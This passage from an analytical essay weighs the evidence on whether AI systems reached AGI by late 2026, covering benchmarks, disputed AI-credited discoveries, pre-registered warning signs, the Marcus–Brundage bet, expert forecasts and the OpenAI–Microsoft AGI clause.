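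Agents still fail many tasks whose results can be checked, so checkability only partly explains where they succeed. Astra fails most of the tasks in AutomationBench, which a program can grade. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Developers can usually test whether such code works. Success probably also depends on how much the agent was trained on similar tasks and how much it has to find out for itself.

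If so, scores on office work should rise quickly once developers train for it. The best score on AutomationBench rose from below 10% in April to at least 41.4% with Astra, and *AssetForge* describes a way to generate more business tasks for training. Gains that depend on such training would make models more useful but wouldn't show that they can handle unfamiliar work. Better judgment in fields where models had little practice, gained from training on mathematics and coding, would be stronger evidence of generality.

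The comparison with AlphaFold is limited because engineers designed AlphaFold for one problem. Astra can solve mathematics problems, learn unfamiliar games and operate office programs, so it isn't a specialist in mathematics, even if it does mathematics best. Its lead over other language models in mathematics is also modest. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scores 170 on a mathematical version of Epoch AI's index and 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

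A proof is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can reason generally or is strong only in fields where answers can be checked, because either would make a proof likely. People had also chosen these problems and stated them precisely, in Riemann's case more than 160 years earlier. A model that regularly posed questions other researchers found worth pursuing would be better evidence of general reasoning.

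### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Nobody yet knew what the new system did. The search was less tightly specified than proving a theorem, since the agents had to recognize something interesting in a huge amount of data.

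Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

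If Anthropic is right about both, the unpublished work didn't reach the agents by either route. Two groups can also find the same thing independently, especially if they search the same databases. But this would not answer Mestre's point about guidance. A biologist who told the agents which kinds of enzyme to look for, or picked the promising result out of hundreds, would deserve much of the credit. The complete instructions and the agents' full list of candidates would help settle how much of the discovery was Claude's.

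### What one model can do by itself

Many of the results that people cite as signs of AGI come from combinations of models, software and people.

| Result | What contributed to it |
|---|---|
| Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | One model, in the same simple harness as its competitors |
| Navier–Stokes proof | A stronger internal OpenAI model, which found the proof, and Astra, which formalized and verified it |
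| 3SUM refutation | An internal Anthropic model, and two researchers who simplified and strengthened its proof |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | About 950 Claude agents, DNA databases and an uncertain amount of human guidance |

Only the first row is direct evidence of how general a single model is. Software can extend a model's abilities even when no person helps the model. For example, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, lets Astra keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of its work. A company can fairly count such tools as part of its product if it attributes the results to the product rather than to the model alone.

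Experiments can partly separate the model's contribution from the person's. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while they spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task and the human role were the same, the difference is evidence about the models. It doesn't show how much of the work Fable 5 could have done unaided, which would require a comparison with runs in which the model worked alone.

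## Warning signs named in advance and expert forecasts

People usually decide that a result is a sign of AGI after they have seen it, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there are 20 impressive feats that AI can't yet perform, and each has an independent 10% chance of being achieved by a specialized system within a few years. The chance that at least one is achieved is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Someone who waits to see what happens will therefore probably find a "sign" even if no general system exists. Naming one feat beforehand lowers the chance of being misled to 10%.

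If a general system would achieve the named feat with probability 0.9, success has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises confidence that the system is general from 20% to 69%. Learning only that the system has achieved at least one of the 20 feats has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14, which raises confidence from 20% to at most 22%.

A feat named in advance isn't necessarily a good sign of general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, as with Deep Blue's victory at chess. The method behind a success can matter as much as the success itself. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo more informative than Deep Blue because its makers had applied fairly general techniques to Go.

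### The "no fire alarm" argument

Yudkowsky argues mainly that no event short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

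Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects signs of AGI to be like the smoke, because someone can always argue that a given feat was easier than it looked.

Yudkowsky also argues that experts can't see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these examples, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He also cites a conference panel where most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident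 AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. The answers were a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.

The events of 2026 support part of his argument. Claims that AGI had arrived in September met immediate objections, as he would have expected. He had guessed skeptics would still be saying that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. An AI model has since produced the proof behind the 3SUM paper, and GPT-4.5 has convinced interrogators that it was human, so skeptics now point to memory and judgment. Those objections may be correct, but his argument implies that people would object either way.

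The social barrier Yudkowsky described largely no longer applies, at least to the heads of AI companies, who now say openly that AGI is close. He had allowed that this might happen shortly before AGI arrived. Whether their openness in 2026 counts against him therefore depends on when AGI arrives, so this part of his argument is hard to test in time to be useful.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, argues instead that continued disagreement shows no system has crossed the threshold, because the disagreement would disappear if one really had. This would be persuasive if people shared a definition of AGI. They don't, so they could keep disagreeing about a system long after it met several of the definitions, which makes the dispute weak evidence in either direction.

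### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed some warning signs to watch for. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's replies.

Etzioni's first warning sign was an AI that formulates its own learning problems, the way a teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive and notices that parallel parking needs work. The others were self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors that can handle most of a doctor's job, and limited versions of the Turing test. He excluded the full Turing test because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He also excluded victories at games, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution.

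Etzioni expected "ample time" to prepare safeguards once one of his warning signs, which he called canaries, appeared. The critic agreed that the signs were reasonable but saw a contradiction. If human-level AI is close when they appear, there may be little time left, and preparation could take years. The critic compared waiting for them to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic begins. This is a strong objection to Etzioni's advice to wait, but it doesn't affect the signs' value as evidence.

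### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding them. Researchers ask experts from several fields what current AI can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with the bottlenecks that AI has to pass to reach something important.

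They illustrated the method using Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. The goal was AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Their graph suggested three canaries. The first was variable binding, the ability to keep a role separate from whatever fills it, as algebra does with x. The second was flexible memory, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The third was positing unobservables, which means using concepts that a scene doesn't directly show, such as another person's intentions.

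Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that their method requires, and call the graph far from definitive. They also warn that such a graph could speed up AI development by showing developers what to work on. The table gives a rough assessment of their canaries and Etzioni's, based mainly on results from earlier sections.

| Sign | State in December 2026 |
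|---|---|
| Formulating its own learning problems | Partly occurred: GPT-6 Astra works out the goals of unfamiliar games, but METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful |
| Self-driving cars at human level | Occurred on many city streets, but not in all conditions |
| AI doctors | No clear case of a system that does most of a doctor's job |
| Limited Turing tests | Occurred |
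| Variable binding | Probably occurred, judging by success in mathematics and programming |
| Flexible memory | Partly occurred: models save and reread notes but don't build lasting skills from experience |
| Positing unobservables | Partly occurred: Astra infers hidden rules in games, but networks can predict orbits without representing the force |

Etzioni expected driving to demand much broader abilities than earlier AI tasks, but it seems to have demanded fewer than he thought. Self-driving cars can't do anything else, however well they drive. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. In November, however, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

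The signs also came in an unexpected order. Etzioni had placed the full Turing test after all his canaries, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of it before any AI doctor existed. Cremer and Whittlestone's graph has a similar problem. They expected variable binding to support mathematics, grammar and flexible memory, but models have become excellent at mathematics and grammar while still struggling with flexible memory. Variable binding may be necessary for flexible memory without being enough for it. Human development may also be a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire abilities.

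Flexible memory now looks like the most useful of these signs to watch. Several definitions of AGI require the ability to learn new skills, and clever prompting can't easily imitate skill that builds up over months.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, the skeptic who objected to Huang's claim, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of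 winning.

A panel of judges will count a task as achieved if they find it was technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system to do it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. The judges have not ruled yet, so the statuses below are estimates from published results.

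| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Unclear; misread images are still a common source of errors |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met; GPT-5 already earned full marks for reading and writing on the ten-ability profile |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Unclear; a single invented fact is a failure |
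| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Partly met: Astra learned the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, but in July models showed little learning at Earthborne Rangers |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear; software can check that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Probably not met; Astra scored 57.9% on the computer tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
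| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No clear case |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No clear case |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Possibly met by the Navier–Stokes proof, if the judges count mathematics and find that people helped little |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can verify | Probably within reach; Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof |

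The last task originally covered any proof in the literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within a short chain of further reading. A system has to convert the proofs in all 20 of 20 papers. Such clarifications are reasonable if both sides agree to them before anyone knows the outcome.

Brundage can fail only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Very few people could do any of these, as a reader pointed out under the announcement, so AI would have to do much more than match an ordinary adult for him to win. A loss caused only by failures at elite creative work would be weak evidence about whether AI has reached human-level generality. The first four tasks, which Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be able to do, matter more for that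 question than the total number passed.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. This is a stricter test of generality than the bet, because the same system has to solve all the tasks that count.

### Metaculus and other written terms

Metaculus also has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The stricter one requires a single system that can do all of the following:

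- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, run by judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from its instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject of the exam collection MMLU, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

The system must also be unified enough to explain its own answers or report on its progress with the car, so four specialist systems packaged together would not qualify. The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, combines a shorter Turing test, Winograd schemas, the mathematics section of the SAT and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

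Both questions have criteria that now work poorly. The easier one refers to the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing-test contest that no longer runs, so someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent. Current models can meet the exam requirements, but contamination makes those scores weak evidence. The stricter question's model car requirement depends on robotics, so that question may stay unresolved for years after software can do most mental work.

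In February 2026, about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard*. The forecast predates Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so it is probably out of date. It also can't be compared directly with a forecast that leaves out physical tasks.

Smaller predictions can be easier to settle. *Hurtling through 2026* pairs easier tasks with harder versions, which can show roughly where a system's limit lies. One easier task is to make a simple visual novel with two hours of play from a one-paragraph prompt. The harder version requires a text game with at least ten hours of play, as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel of similarly high quality. According to two language models the author consulted in August, AI could probably already do the easier task. They cited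 games on sale that developers advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the author suspected that people had given the AI much more than one paragraph of guidance for most of them.

### Hassabis's test of discovery

Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

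The date cutoff is meant to rule out contamination, since nobody in 1911 had written down general relativity. Testers would have to remove every later edition, footnote and wrongly dated document. They would also have to avoid hints, such as a prompt that suggests treating gravity as the curvature of space and time, which was one of Einstein's main ideas. The system could check its work against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

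The system would have to identify its best theory without help, because if it proposed thousands and a modern physicist picked the right one, much of the credit would belong to the physicist. Success would then be excellent evidence that AI can produce a new scientific theory from old knowledge. Failure would be weak evidence against human-level generality, because almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed. Language models also learn from large amounts of data, so the smaller amount of text available from before 1911 might handicap the system.

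### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported on a survey of 475 AI researchers. Voss (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI soon from new methods. It is also unclear whether later advances in reinforcement learning and memory tools count as scaling a current approach or as new methods.

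Wording can change the answers to such surveys by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked about every task instead, and their figure was 44 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, the gap suggests that many respondents had no stable estimate.

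More specific forecasts can be checked, and many were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports on a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

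He found the same pattern on benchmarks. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, underestimated progress even more than AI experts did. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. They were wrong about how quickly AI would master difficult, checkable problems, but this doesn't mean they were equally wrong about general ability at work.

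Forecasts by company leaders have often erred the other way. As of early September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its sample favors bold ones, and its grades don't reflect how close a miss was. *2025 in AI predictions* likewise marks as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, although it was far closer than the researchers' median of 2054.

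Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This gives some reason to take their current forecasts seriously, but predicting better test scores is easier than predicting AGI, which has no agreed test.

In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, forecasts a less demanding milestone, "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that Legg means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that. In November he raised his estimate for minimal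 AGI to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

The two forecasts are compatible because Hassabis's definition includes abilities that Legg assigns to full AGI. Legg's forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline and a probability, but he and his critics could still disagree at the end of 2027 about which tasks most people typically perform. Legg acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast that generality is much harder to measure than performance at a specific task.

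### AGI as a legal trigger

For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received exclusive commercial rights to its models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep such an important technology from becoming one company's property, but the contract didn't define AGI. In 2023 the companies added the profit test of about $100 billion.

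Under that clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it. The companies partly addressed this conflict in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026, they removed AGI as a trigger. Microsoft's license now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

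When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" a little over four months later, his words therefore had no effect on the contract. This removed one motive to exaggerate but left another, because OpenAI was launching a product. It also meant nobody had to test the claim. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way. The three leaders had similar financial interests and access to the same systems but gave different answers, so incentives alone can't explain what they said.

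In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The profit test fits this description well. But commercial interests can also make a standard too strict. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI is already here, complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning because those qualities are profitable (as reported by Johnson). A buyer may reasonably want both, but no human employee is perfectly reliable or learns instantly.

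The independent panel would have had to decide whether a particular system was AGI, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Its members would first have had to agree on a definition and on what evidence would satisfy it. The companies dropped the trigger six months after agreeing to the panel, before OpenAI had made a declaration for the panel to judge.
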